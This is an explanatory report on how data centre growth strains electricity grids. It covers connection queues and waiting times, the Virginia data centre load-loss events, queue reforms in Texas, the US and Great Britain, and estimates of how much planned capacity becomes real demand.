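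When power lines are full, grid operators can pay power stations on the far side to produce less and more expensive ones near the demand to produce more. The IEA found that the cost of managing such congestion tripled in Germany, Great Britain and the United States between 2019 and 2022, and rose sixfold in the Netherlands. High gas prices and wind farms far from cities account for some of the increase, so the figures reflect how full the lines have become but don't measure the effect of data centres.

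Some authorities have responded by limiting connections. Amsterdam, Singapore and Santa Clara in California have considered or imposed moratoriums on new data centres. In Alberta, Canada, developers asked for 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator set a temporary cap of 1.2 GW. The IEA reported the Alberta figures in April 2026, so it had compared requests with peak demand in at least one market before its November Outlook.

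### Northern Virginia

Loudoun and Prince William Counties, just outside Washington, D.C., together form the world's largest data centre market. According to *Energy and AI*, they had more than 5 GW installed and another 3 GW under development.

The Northern Virginia cluster began with fibre. When the internet became a commercial network in the 1990s, one of the four official points where networks exchanged traffic was there. But the area became the largest data centre market only in 2016, and its capacity has since grown by about 20% a year. The IEA attributes most of the growth to favourable policy, affordable power and skilled workers, which suggests that fibre gave the area an early advantage but contributed little to its later growth.

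In July 2022 Dominion, the local utility, warned developers that it might not be able to serve new data centres in eastern Loudoun County for several years. Dominion had enough generation, but the lines into the area could not carry more power. It resumed some connections later that year and began building new high-voltage lines.

The shortage is also visible in prices. PJM, the regional grid operator, runs auctions in which power stations commit to being available in a future year. In the July 2024 auction, power stations in Dominion's zone won about $444 per megawatt-day, compared with about $270 in most of the region. Cheaper power stations elsewhere in PJM could not fully cover the shortage because the transmission lines into the zone limit its imports.

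Data centres bring the two counties jobs and tax revenue, but residents increasingly object to the look of the buildings and the noise of cooling units and backup generators. Their opposition can delay both the data centres and the new transmission lines.

### Dublin

Dublin attracted American technology companies with its low corporate tax, English-speaking workers, cool climate and undersea cables to Britain and the United States. The city became one of Europe's five main data centre hubs, with Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam and Paris, although Ireland's grid is much smaller than the national grids serving the other four.

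In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told the grid companies to consider where a data centre wanted to connect and whether it would have its own power generation. EirGrid, the national grid operator, then in effect stopped offering new connections around Dublin. Early reports gave 2028 as the expected end of the pause, but in 2025 the IEA listed Dublin as paused until 2030.

Data centres' demand kept growing during the pause because developers who already had contracts could still build and fill their sites. Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 18% in 2022 to 22% in 2024. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the pause with a policy that allows new data centres to connect if they meet conditions, including providing generation or storage to match their demand.

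Dublin is a less clear case of local shortage than Loudoun County. Wind farms in the west and north of Ireland sometimes have to cut their output because the grid can't take all of it, so some power goes to waste while Dublin has no room for new customers. But Ireland as a whole was also short of dependable generation in the early 2020s, which stronger lines into Dublin would not have solved.

### Johor

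Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, shows how quickly a cluster can form. Singapore, which has little land and imports nearly all its fuel, stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with strict limits. Developers turned to Johor, where land and power were cheaper and the peninsular Malaysian grid had spare generating capacity. Johor's operating data centre capacity grew from about 10 MW in 2021 to several hundred megawatts by 2025.

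Most of the Johor sites are within about 60 km of central Singapore, so the move added only around a millisecond of delay. The IEA treats Singapore and Johor as one regional hub and expects it to help more than double Southeast Asia's data centre electricity use by 2030. Singapore's limits moved much of the new demand to Malaysia's grid without breaking up the cluster.

Johor has since also become more selective. By late 2024, a state committee had rejected nearly 30% of the data centre applications it considered, because of their water and power use.

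### When data centres switch to backup together

Large loads affect voltage as well as the amount of power a district needs. Heavy current in the lines pulls the local voltage down, so operators install equipment such as capacitor banks to hold it up. If the load suddenly disappears, the capacitors stay connected and the voltage jumps.

The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, surveyed 23 utilities, mostly in North America, about the effects of data centres. The percentages the IEA quotes work out to six utilities with problems from fast changes in load, five with overloaded equipment and four with voltage outside its limits. The sample is small, but it suggests that data centres cause these problems for some utilities and not others.

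Data centres have batteries that take over within milliseconds if the grid voltage dips, and diesel generators for longer cuts. This protects the servers, but the grid loses the site's whole demand at once. The sudden loss is most serious when many sites react to the same fault.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and left a permanent fault. The *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's main grids, reconstructs what followed. The review does not name the area, but PJM places the event in Dominion's zone.

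Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried three times from each end to switch it back on, as it normally would, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault didn't clear, and together with the failed attempts it caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage nearby to 25% to 40% of normal.

About 1,500 MW of data centre demand left the grid, all of it disconnected by the customers' own equipment. Some 1,260 MW dropped off at the third dip, about 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours. Many sites had controls that switched them to backup power after a set number of dips, typically three within a minute, and kept them there until staff reconnected them by hand. Some other sites used a flywheel and diesel engine instead of batteries, and staff usually have to switch these back too.

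With less demand on the system, frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators had to disconnect capacitor banks to bring it down. Neither reached a dangerous level. Frequency changed so little because the grid covers most of eastern North America. The same loss on an island grid such as Ireland's would be far more serious. NERC was worried mainly because planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, but not for the sudden loss of this much demand.

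### What grid authorities have done since

According to *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*, a summary by the compliance consultancy Certrec, NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024 and in July 2025 published a paper on the risks they pose. NERC's January 2025 review of the disturbance had already advised grid companies to ask large customers for models of how their equipment responds to faults, and to agree with them how fast they may reconnect.

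These steps did not prevent further losses. About 1,500 MW more dropped off in Dominion's zone in February 2025. On 22 July 2026 a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service, leading to the largest such event PJM has recorded. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup first. This loss of load raised the voltage, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, to disconnect. Load across PJM fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW (3.8%). The two groups' combined demand was slightly more than that drop, perhaps because some sites had already reconnected. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes; NERC's standards allow 30.

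Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were too sensitive to voltage and disconnected too early. POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, blames poor coordination instead. Utilities and data centre designers chose their settings separately, and operators reused designs across campuses, so thousands of devices reacted the same way.

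The coordination argument fits the 2024 event well, because the dip counters clashed with the attempts to restore the line, but it fits the July 2026 event less well. PJM's preliminary account of that event mentions no repeated attempts, and nearly 3 GW of load disconnected after a single fault that the grid's equipment had cleared correctly. Removing the counters would probably have prevented most of the 2024 loss, but preventing another event like the one in 2026 would also require data centres to tolerate deeper dips and higher voltages.

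Regulators now want data centres to "ride through" short disturbances by staying connected or reconnecting quickly. Texas introduced ride-through requirements on 1 August 2026. In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity in the United States, ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for data centres and similar loads by the end of the year. PJM expects that first set to leave out minimum ride-through requirements, which should follow in 2027.

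PJM proposed connection requirements for large computing loads in September (PJM, 2026), and on 16 November it asked FERC to approve rules to keep data centres connected during disturbances (PJM, 2026). *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC also submitted a proposal that month.

Existing sites may be the harder problem. The engineer writing in POWER Magazine expects that some operators will only need to adjust their settings, while others would need design changes that take years. Some of the equipment now running can't ride through a disturbance at all.

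## How connection queues work and how long they run

Developers can build a data centre in one to three years, but new grid infrastructure takes five to fifteen years to plan, permit and complete, according to the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026). This gap causes much of the wait for a connection. The rest comes from how grid companies process requests, which regulators can change faster than new power lines can be built.

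### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer wants a 300 MW grid connection for a data centre. It applies to the local grid company, which asks where the site is, how much power it will draw each year and what equipment it will contain. The developer pays a fee or deposit and usually has to show a right to the land. ComEd, the utility for Chicago and northern Illinois, charges a refundable deposit of $1 million for data centres of 50 MW or more. That would be about $3,300 per megawatt for this site, a tiny part of the project's cost.

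The IEA notes that developers often ask for more power than they need in the first few years. This makes sense for them, since asking for more later could mean rejoining the queue.

The engineering study comes next. Engineers add the 300 MW to a computer model of the network as they expect it to look on the connection date, with every project ahead in the queue already running. They remove each line and transformer from the model in turn to check that nothing else overloads. They also test the voltage, the current that would flow in a fault, and the effect of the whole site switching off at once.

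The computer runs in a connection study are quick, and most of the time goes on waiting for engineers to start, getting usable equipment data from the developer and agreeing results with neighbouring grid companies. MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States, has automated part of its main study and expects processing times to fall by a factor of eight. Australia has set strict deadlines for its grid companies to reply, and American regulators now fine transmission companies that are late finishing studies of new power stations.

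The study ends with a list of works and a price. The developer normally pays for the line and substation that only it will use. Some grid companies also bill the developer for reinforcements deeper in the network, which other customers will use too, while others spread that cost over everyone's bills. Once it has the price, the developer can accept the offer, ask for less power or withdraw.

If it accepts, the two sides sign a contract, often after months of negotiation over security payments and the connection date. Some contracts commit the customer for much longer than construction takes. Under Dominion's new terms, which Virginia's regulator approved in November 2025, large users must pay at least 60% of the generation costs and 85% of the network costs of the power they applied for. This minimum applies for 14 years, even if they use less power.

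The grid company usually orders the large equipment and begins building only after that. Connecting the new equipment can also mean switching off existing lines for days or weeks. Operators allow this mainly in spring and autumn, when the rest of the network has room to carry the load, so a crew that misses its slot in April may have to wait until October. The last step, testing and energising, takes weeks or a few months.

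### When a project ahead drops out

Each study assumes that the projects ahead will go ahead, so a withdrawal can make the results for everyone behind it wrong. Suppose a substation has 100 MW to spare, and three data centres apply to connect there in this order:

| Project | Request | Works the study finds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 MW | None, because A uses the spare capacity | $0 |
| B | 200 MW | A transformer that adds 250 MW | $40 million |
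| C | 300 MW | A line that adds 250 MW, on top of the 50 MW that B's transformer leaves over | $150 million |

If B withdraws, nobody has paid for the transformer. C now needs both the transformer and the line to get its 300 MW, and its bill rises from $150 million to $190 million. But if C cuts its request to 250 MW, the transformer alone is enough. C then pays $40 million and doesn't have to wait for a new line. The engineers have to redo the study before C's developer learns any of this, and a fourth project behind C must wait for the developer's decision.

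C may find the new bill too high and withdraw as well, which sets off another round. According to the IEA, developers often withdraw after a restudy changes the works or the connection date. By the end of 2024, developers had built only 8% of the battery projects that applied for an American connection between 2000 and 2019. Batteries are an extreme case, but loads and power stations share the same lines, so a battery or wind farm that drops out can also change the study results for a data centre.

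### Waiting times by place

Published waiting times are hard to compare because some end at an offer, some at a contract and some when the power comes on. The figures below for Virginia, London and the Netherlands are widely reported upper limits, so many projects there wait less.

| Place | Wait | Date of figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia (Dominion) | Up to 7 years for sites above 100 MW | 2024 | Time to power |
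| West London | Until about 2035 for some large new users, or about 13 years | 2022 | Time to power |
| Netherlands | Up to about 10 years in the most congested areas | 2025 | Time to power |
| Dublin | No new offers for about 4 years | November 2021 to December 2025 | Time to an offer |
| California (PG&E), before new rules | 18–22 months, according to the IEA | 2025 | Probably time to a contract |
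| California (PG&E), if the applicant pays for works upfront | 2–5 months, according to the IEA | 2025 | Probably time to a contract |
| Central United States (SPP) | 90 days for sites that bring generation or accept cuts, according to the IEA | September 2025 | Time to an offer |
| Texas (ERCOT) | No fixed length: the state paused new connections pending an audit | August 2026 | Time to approval |

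The IEA describes the Californian figures only as connection timelines. They are very unlikely to cover the full wait for electricity, because PG&E could not order and install a large transformer in two to five months. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across a strip of states from North Dakota to Oklahoma, promises a study and an approval within 90 days, but a developer there could still wait years for electricity.

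In Northern Virginia, a developer who started a two-year build on the day it applied for a grid connection could finish the data centre and then wait five years for power. Servers would lose much of their value in that time, so developers generally don't buy them until they trust the connection date. Developers also apply early, often before they are sure they will build, which lengthens the queue.

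Data centres can also delay connections for other customers. By 2022, those near the fibre routes west of London had reserved so much grid capacity that housing developers in three boroughs faced delays of more than a decade.

American power stations that opened in 2023 had typically waited about five years after first requesting a connection. That figure covers only finished projects, not those that are still in the queue or were withdrawn, so it is a poor guide to how long someone applying today will wait.

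### What the 2,500 GW figure contains

Articles about data centres often quote the IEA's figure of more than 2,500 GW stalled in connection queues worldwide, but most of it is generation and storage. Batteries International (2026), a trade publication, took the two largest parts from the IEA's report: at least 1,700 GW of renewable energy projects in advanced stages, and more than 600 GW of batteries. That leaves roughly:

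2,500 GW − 1,700 GW − 600 GW = 200 GW.

All large loads, including factories and data centres, would then make up about 8% of the total. This remainder is approximate because all three published figures are minimums. It also looks too small to include every request, since ERCOT's queue of large users alone was already that large. The IEA probably left out many load requests, perhaps because they were at an early stage.

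The total has no simple physical meaning either, because it adds supply to demand. If a 500 MW wind farm and a 500 MW data centre are waiting for the same new line, they count as 1,000 MW, even though the wind farm could supply the data centre on a windy day. The total is a fair measure of how much work grid companies have ahead of them, but it can't be compared with peak demand the way the capacity of a market's planned data centres can.

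### How the IEA reached 1,600 GW

In its press release, *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026), the IEA said that better use of existing grids could allow "up to 1 600 gigawatts" of these projects to connect in the near term. This is the top of a range that starts at 1,200 GW, and the range covers projects in advanced stages only. It has two parts:

- 750–900 GW from non-firm agreements, under which the grid company may limit a user's power at certain times in return for an earlier connection.
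- 450–700 GW from upgrades to existing lines and substations.

The IEA collected case studies and papers on how much capacity each upgrade technology had released on real networks. It then applied those gains to data on each region's grid: the length of its lines at each voltage, the type of wire, the number of circuits, congestion, and average and peak demand. The table gives the result for each technology used alone.

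| Upgrade | How it works | Capacity if used alone | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic line rating | Operators load a line more heavily when wind or cold air cools it | 165–230 GW | 1–2 years |
| Dynamic transformer rating | Operators do the same with transformers | 75–115 GW | 1–2 years |
| Topology optimisation | Software finds switch settings that move power off full lines | 75–120 GW | 1–2 years |
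| Advanced power flow control | Devices on the lines push power onto emptier routes | 165–260 GW | 2–3 years |
| Storage as a transmission asset | Batteries cover for a failed line, so less spare room is necessary | 95–140 GW | 2–3 years |
| Reconductoring | Crews hang higher-capacity wires on existing towers | 255–320 GW | 3–4 years |
| Voltage uprating | Crews rebuild a line to run at a higher voltage | 360–460 GW | 4–7 years |

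These add up to 1,190–1,645 GW, but the IEA's combined figure is 450–700 GW, about 40% of the sum, because several of the technologies relieve the same bottleneck. A second fix adds little capacity to a line if the first was enough.

Power flow devices in northern England released more than 2 GW, over 4% of Great Britain's peak, and similar projects in Colombia released 1.2 GW, almost 12% of the country's peak. But scaling these results up to the whole world assumes that the remaining lines are about as promising as the ones where companies chose to try the technology first. The IEA also warns that its method leaves out voltage limits, fault currents and substation capacity. Many data centres cannot connect because a substation is full.

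The label "near term" is also optimistic for part of the total. Voltage uprating adds more capacity than any other single upgrade, but it takes four to seven years, longer than building a data centre. Dynamic line rating is much quicker, but the extra capacity depends on the weather. With it, lines can typically carry 20–30% more for about 90% of the year. The other 10% is likely to include hot, still days, when lines cool slowly and, in many places, air conditioning pushes demand to its peak.

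The estimate is therefore more encouraging for grids in general than for data centres. Most of the advanced-stage projects it covers are wind farms, solar farms and batteries, and much of the capacity it includes is unavailable at certain times. A developer who insists on a firm connection can use only some of that capacity.

### Transformers, cables, permits and people

After a contract is signed, the wait for equipment often determines how long a connection takes. In early 2025 the IEA put the wait at two to three years for cables and up to four years for large transformers. In the United States at the end of 2023, the wait was roughly three years for high-voltage circuit breakers, a main part of the switchgear that connects and isolates lines. The IEA's April 2026 report on data centres found that transformer supplies had tightened further over the previous year.

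Large transformers are slow to make because nearly every one is custom-built. Workers wind the copper by hand around a core made of a steel that few mills produce. They then dry the insulation for days and test the finished unit at full voltage. It can weigh 300 tonnes, so moving it may require a special railway wagon and a survey of every bridge on the way. Manufacturers have been cautious about adding factories because earlier booms left them with too many. According to the IEA, prices of key grid components have nearly doubled in five years.

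Some grid companies now order standard transformers before they know which project will use them. This works less well for the largest units, whose voltage and size have to match a particular substation.

Permits take even longer for new lines. A line crosses many landowners' property and often several local authorities' areas. Any of these landowners or authorities may object, and courts may then review the decision. SunZia, a line of about 890 km from New Mexico to Arizona, was first proposed in 2006 and began construction in 2023. In Germany, the SuedLink cable from the windy north to the industrial south was due in 2022. It is now due in 2028, largely because the government decided to bury it after local protests.

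The IEA found that the growing number of data centre projects is straining planning and regulatory systems, which delays grid connections and other approvals.

Labour is harder to measure. An American line worker needs about four years of apprenticeship, and engineers who design protection systems need at least as long. Data centre developers compete with grid companies for the same electricians and engineers, and can usually pay more. Money helps, but it can't solve this quickly on its own. The IEA estimates that yearly grid investment must rise by about half, from $400 billion, by 2030 to meet demand.

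### From first come, first served to first ready

Most queues began by studying requests in the order they arrived. This is fair and easy to run when there are few requests, but when there are many, it encourages developers to apply as early as possible, because a place in the queue costs little and may become valuable. A developer with land, permits and customers can then wait for years behind one that has none of these.

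Regulators have tried several ways to change this. The mildest is to charge more. Amprion, a German grid operator, introduced a €50,000 processing fee and then reported that developers were no longer pursuing 65% of the battery projects in its queue. AEP Ohio required large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted power for up to 12 years, and its requests fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. The drop at AEP Ohio seems to be better evidence for firm financial commitments than for fees, because a long contract costs far more than any application fee.

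Readiness tests assign places in the queue by evidence of progress instead of date of application. A developer has to reach milestones, such as control of the land or a planning permit, and loses its place if it misses them. These tests risk favouring large companies, which can buy land and pay lawyers before they know whether they will get power.

Batch studies deal with the restudy problem. Engineers study all the requests that arrive in a certain period together, and the applicants share the cost of the works. In the example above, the three data centres would together need both the transformer and the line. If they split the $190 million by megawatt, each would pay about $0.32 million per megawatt. A would pay $32 million instead of nothing, and C would pay $95 million instead of $150 million.

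If B dropped out, the cost for the other two would rise to about $0.48 million per megawatt, so one project's decision still affects the rest. But the engineers can redo a single group study on a set date instead of a chain of separate ones. Batches work best with readiness tests, since a group with many doubtful projects will shrink and need another study.

Other authorities choose between projects by the benefits they offer. Spain is auctioning 3.7 GW of capacity for large loads and gives priority to the projects that cut carbon emissions most. The Dutch regulator is working on a priority order that puts projects that relieve congestion first, then hospitals and security services, then housing, schools and public transport. An ordinary data centre belongs to none of these groups and would wait behind all of them.

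### Texas

Texas has changed its rules more than most places, and its queue has grown anyway. Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. It covers new users of 75 MW or more, and applies the usual tests for serious intent:

- The developer must show that it controls the site.
- It must pay at least $100,000 for the first screening study.
- It must disclose any similar request whose approval would lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one.
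- It must make a financial commitment, on terms that the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) sets.

The law also requires sites that connect after 2025 to have equipment that allows the grid company to cut their supply in an emergency. It lets ERCOT direct some of them to use their backup generators.

Walton (2026) reported in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* that ERCOT's queue of large users roughly doubled in the six months to June 2026, reaching 438 GW. Data centres made up almost 90% of the queue, or nearly 390 GW. That is about 4.5 times the state's August 2023 peak, compared with at least 1.6 times a few months earlier. By August 2026, the estimate for the whole queue was 474 GW.

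The fee's small size helps explain why it has not deterred many developers. A 1 GW data centre costs at least $10 billion, so the $100,000 fee is at most 0.001% of the cost. Some developers may also have hurried to apply before the stricter terms took effect.

In June 2026, Texas approved a batch process in which ERCOT would study a first group of projects, called "Batch Zero", together. CenterPoint, the utility for the Houston area, expected about 14 GW of its projects to qualify (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*). The utility forecast that demand on its network would rise 50% by the end of 2029.

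On 3 August, Abbott ordered a pause on all new data centre connections and an audit of every request in the queue. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT delayed Batch Zero because of the pause and audit. Developers must disclose who owns and finances each project, how much water it will use and how it will affect local communities. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that those that don't could lose access to the grid.

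The Texas audit may remove requests for projects that nobody intends to build, but it also delays projects that are ready. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centres and cost their developers up to $15 billion, according to *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026). That is up to about $300 million per gigawatt, far more than any application fee.

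ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, and officials warned that the pause could also affect its next long-term demand forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). In mid-September it was still preparing to survey more than 400 data centres (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). More than a year after Senate Bill 6 became law, the queue in Texas had more than doubled, and the governor had put the new study process on hold. The state had barely begun to use batches or readiness tests, so this doesn't show that they fail.

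### United States federal rules

Federal reform started with power stations. Order No. 2023, which FERC issued in July 2023, required transmission companies to study new generators in groups and to put the projects that are most ready first. A developer must show that it has rights to at least 90% of the land when it applies, and pay a deposit as evidence that the project is commercially serious. Data centres benefit only indirectly, if the power stations that would supply them connect sooner.

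States and utilities have set most of the rules for connecting large users. In October 2025 the Department of Energy directed FERC to consider national rules for loads above 20 MW that connect directly to the interstate transmission network. The department's proposal would speed up studies, let a data centre and a power station on the same site apply together, and have large users share the cost of upgrades.

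The main dispute is over who has authority, because a data centre's connection involves both interstate transmission, which FERC regulates, and sales to final customers, which states regulate. Supporters of federal rules argue that one standard would stop developers from shopping around among utilities. Many state regulators reply that they answer to the households who will pay if a utility builds for a data centre that never arrives. FERC was still considering the proposal in early 2026. Even a strong rule would have little effect in Texas, because most of ERCOT's grid is outside FERC's authority over transmission.

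FERC has moved faster on narrower questions. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centres that connect beside power stations. Its July 2026 order on reliability standards covers how large users behave once connected, so it does not shorten the wait.

### Great Britain

Great Britain has gone furthest in clearing an old queue, though mainly for generation and storage. By 2025, developers held or wanted connections for more than 700 GW of projects, many times what the country could use. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that plans the British grid, stopped ordering the queue by application date alone. To keep a firm connection date, the developer of a power station or battery must now show that the project is ready, for example through land rights, and that it fits the technology mix in the government's energy plan. NESO studies the qualifying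 projects in batches.

In December 2025 NESO announced that about 280 GW of generation and storage had qualified. This meant that more than half of the capacity in the old queue had lost its priority within a year. Fees and deposits alone have usually worked much more slowly. It is too early to tell whether the remaining projects will connect on time, since they still need the same lines and transformers.

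The reform was weaker on data centres. The energy plan limits how much wind, solar and battery capacity can keep a place in the queue, but sets no such limit for large users. Large users' connection requests tripled from about 41 GW in November 2024 to about 125 GW in June 2025, while NESO was reforming the rest of the queue. In early 2026 Ofgem, the energy regulator, began asking for views on tougher tests for these users.

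The government has given some data centres a faster route to a grid connection. In AI Growth Zones, large AI sites that it considers strategically important can reserve connection points and get priority for capacity that speculative projects give up. According to the IEA, developers will also be able to build their own high-voltage lines and substations. This could help where the grid company is short of staff, but not where both are waiting for transformers from the same factory. When capacity is scarce, moving one site up the queue also pushes another user back.

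## How much of the planned capacity will become demand

Even after a grid company has cleared the weakest projects from its queue, it doesn't know how much power the rest will draw. The IEA's comparison assumes that developers build everything they have planned. Three more numbers are necessary to get from planned capacity to a likely increase in peak demand:

added peak = planned capacity × realisation rate × utilisation × share drawn at the system's peak hour.

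The realisation rate is the share of planned capacity that developers build and connect. In the formula, utilisation is a data centre's highest power draw as a share of the power its developer requested. The last factor is the site's draw during the grid's peak hour, as a share of the site's highest draw.

### A market with 14 GW planned

Take an invented market with a peak demand of 10 GW and 14 GW of planned data centres, a ratio of 1.4. Suppose developers build 40% of the capacity, the sites' highest draw is 70% of what they asked for, and they draw 95% of that when the grid peaks:

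14 GW × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 3.7 GW.

If every project were built, peak demand would rise by 9.3 GW. This is less than the current peak of 10 GW, although planned capacity is well above that. To add more than 10 GW, all the sites would have to be built and draw over 71% of their requested power at the peak hour.

| Realisation rate | Utilisation | Share at the peak hour | Added peak |
|---|---|---|---|
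| 100% | 100% | 100% | 14 GW |
| 100% | 70% | 95% | 9.3 GW |
| 40% | 70% | 95% | 3.7 GW |
| 40% | 45% | 61% | 1.5 GW |
| 16% | 70% | 95% | 1.5 GW |

The 45% and 61% figures are close to what researchers have found in Texas. If the market has 11.5 GW of dependable capacity, which gives it an ordinary reserve margin of 15%, the demand in either of the last two rows would use up the whole reserve.

A single realisation rate works best where there are many projects. In the Middle East, developers plan almost 10 GW, roughly ten times the region's installed capacity, and much of it is in a few huge campuses. The IEA warns that losing or delaying one such project could change a region's outlook. In such a region, a 40% rate is an average of very different outcomes.

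The factors also affect each other. A developer with a signed tenant is more likely to finish the building and to fill it, so the completed projects may have higher utilisation than the average proposed project would have had.

### Duplicate and speculative requests

Suppose a cloud company wants one 500 MW campus and would accept any of four locations. Its developer applies to a utility in each location, and the four requests add 2 GW to planned capacity. The company will build at most 500 MW, so the realisation rate for these requests can't exceed 25%.

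If all four utilities are in one market, that market's total is 1.5 GW too high. If they are in four markets, each total is reasonable alone, because the campus could be built there, but adding the totals together counts it four times. Planned capacity could therefore exceed peak demand in several markets even if there are too few real projects to exceed it in all of them.

Rival developers can have the same effect without filing duplicate applications. If three of them each plan a campus for the same tenant, two will end up without a tenant. Other developers apply with no tenant in mind, because land sells for much more with a grid connection.

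Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of duplicates, but data from Texas give some indication. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a 2026 study by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues for the consultancy DNV and ERCOT, used a commercial database of announced data centres that listed 29.3 GW under construction or planned in ERCOT's area in July 2025. The IEA put ERCOT's queue of large users at 130 GW in April 2025. If three-quarters of that queue was data centres, as in December 2024, developers had requested about 98 GW, more than three times the announced capacity in the database.

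Some developers keep real projects secret, so duplicates and speculation don't explain the whole difference. However, Rosenberg and colleagues also checked 40 of the 244 data centre requests in a log from Texas utilities, and concluded that these 40 included most of the viable ones. Many of the large projects in the log had no identifying information that the researchers could check.

ERCOT's screening excluded more than half of the requested capacity. Figures from 28 July 2026 show that about 205 GW of the roughly 498 GW requested was eligible for Batch Zero, ERCOT's first group study (ERCOT, 2026). About 274 GW, in 315 projects, had no qualifying study, which may only mean that those projects are at an early stage. Another 20 GW was excluded because the developers had not submitted a computer model of their equipment. The eligible total was about twice the "100+ GW" that ERCOT (2026) had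 expected in its June newsletter, so more developers had done the early work than it thought.

Projects that developers announce publicly seem to be built much more often than connection requests are. Between August 2024 and July 2025, installed data centre capacity in ERCOT's area rose from 5.8 GW to 9.0 GW. Developers had 9.3 GW under construction or planned at the start, so up to a third of it opened within a year. That is a high share, because construction alone takes 18 to 30 months in Texas. Rosenberg and colleagues judged that developers would probably finish a large part of what they had announced by 2025. A realisation rate of 40% may therefore be too low for announced projects in Texas and too high for connection requests.

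Some announced projects also fall through. Local opposition blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, and developers in China have recently cancelled many. A tenant's withdrawal doesn't always reduce demand, though. OpenAI and Oracle dropped plans to expand the Stargate campus in Abilene, according to a March 2026 news report that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, but Meta was in talks to take capacity there.

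### AEP Ohio asks for a commitment

The clearest evidence of what happens when requests become expensive comes from AEP Ohio, the utility for Columbus and much of the rest of the state. In March 2023 it stopped signing agreements with new data centres in central Ohio because its transmission lines could not serve them all.

In July 2025, Ohio's regulator approved a rule that new data centres above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of their contracted power for 12 years, including a ramp-up period of up to four years. Customers must also prove that they can afford the payments, and must pay a fee if they leave early. Requests then fell by 57%, from 30 GW to 13 GW.

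Duplicate and speculative projects probably account for much of the drop, but the terms also discourage oversized requests. A developer that expects to use 300 MW might request 500 MW to be safe, but it would then have to pay for at least 425 MW. If it requests 350 MW instead, the minimum is about 298 MW, which it expects to use anyway. Its request falls by 30%, but its expected demand is unchanged. Other developers may have taken real projects to utilities with easier terms.

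The remaining 13 GW is still only requests, so 43% is at best an upper limit on the share of the original 30 GW that will become demand. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a February 2026 Utility Dive article in which manufacturers that buy power from AEP accused it of inflating data centre demand even after it had halved its forecast.

### Limits on chips and finance

Developers can request any amount of power, but they all buy AI chips from the same few factories. Since late 2025, the component in shortest supply has been high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. A leading system had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

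Memory makers' inventories fell from almost four months of supply in late 2024 to about three weeks of supply a year later. A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation, so the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until late 2027. It cites analysts' estimates that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year worldwide until then.

Adding another 20% for cooling and electrical losses gives about 30 GW of data centres a year. At that rate, supplying the nearly 390 GW requested in Texas would take the whole world's output for 13 years, and supplying the UK's 50 GW of proposed schemes would take 20 months. Some of the sites would house ordinary servers, which need much less of this memory, but AI accounts for most of the recent surge in requests.

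Money is another limit. An advanced AI data centre costs $40–50 billion per gigawatt, including its computers. At the lower price, the Texas requests would cost nearly $16 trillion. The IEA's projection implies that companies will invest $3.9 trillion in data centres worldwide between 2026 and 2030.

Even that smaller sum depends on lenders. The largest cloud companies and some newer rivals will spend almost all the cash from their operations in 2026 on capital projects, so they are borrowing more. AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025. Shares in the newer cloud companies more than doubled between March and October 2025, then lost almost all of that gain by February 2026 as investors worried about returns. If credit becomes harder to get, many projects could fail at the same time, including some that already have land and a grid contract.

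### What running data centres draw

Once open, a data centre rarely uses all the power its developer requested. Engineers size the connection for every server running at full load on the hottest day, with room for later growth. Tenants in shared buildings also tend to reserve more power than they use.

Rosenberg and colleagues had meter readings from 54 sites in Texas up to the end of August 2025. At sites that had operated for at least four and a half years, the average highest draw levelled off at 40–50% of the approved power after about two years. On an ordinary day, the sites' peak was only about 20% of the approved power for the first 1,000 days, then rose gradually to 30% by the end of the records, after about five and a half years.

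These values may be too low for new AI sites. A data centre with that much history by August 2025 must have opened by early 2021, before the AI boom. The full sample had 28 cloud sites, 13 cryptocurrency mines and 7 shared data centres, but only 6 AI sites. A company that has waited years for power and paid for scarce chips also has a strong reason to use them quickly.

Ireland's figures fit the Texas range, although they are less direct. Data centres there drew an average of 0.8 GW, which is 44% of the 1.8 GW under contract in 2021. The contracted total included unfinished sites.

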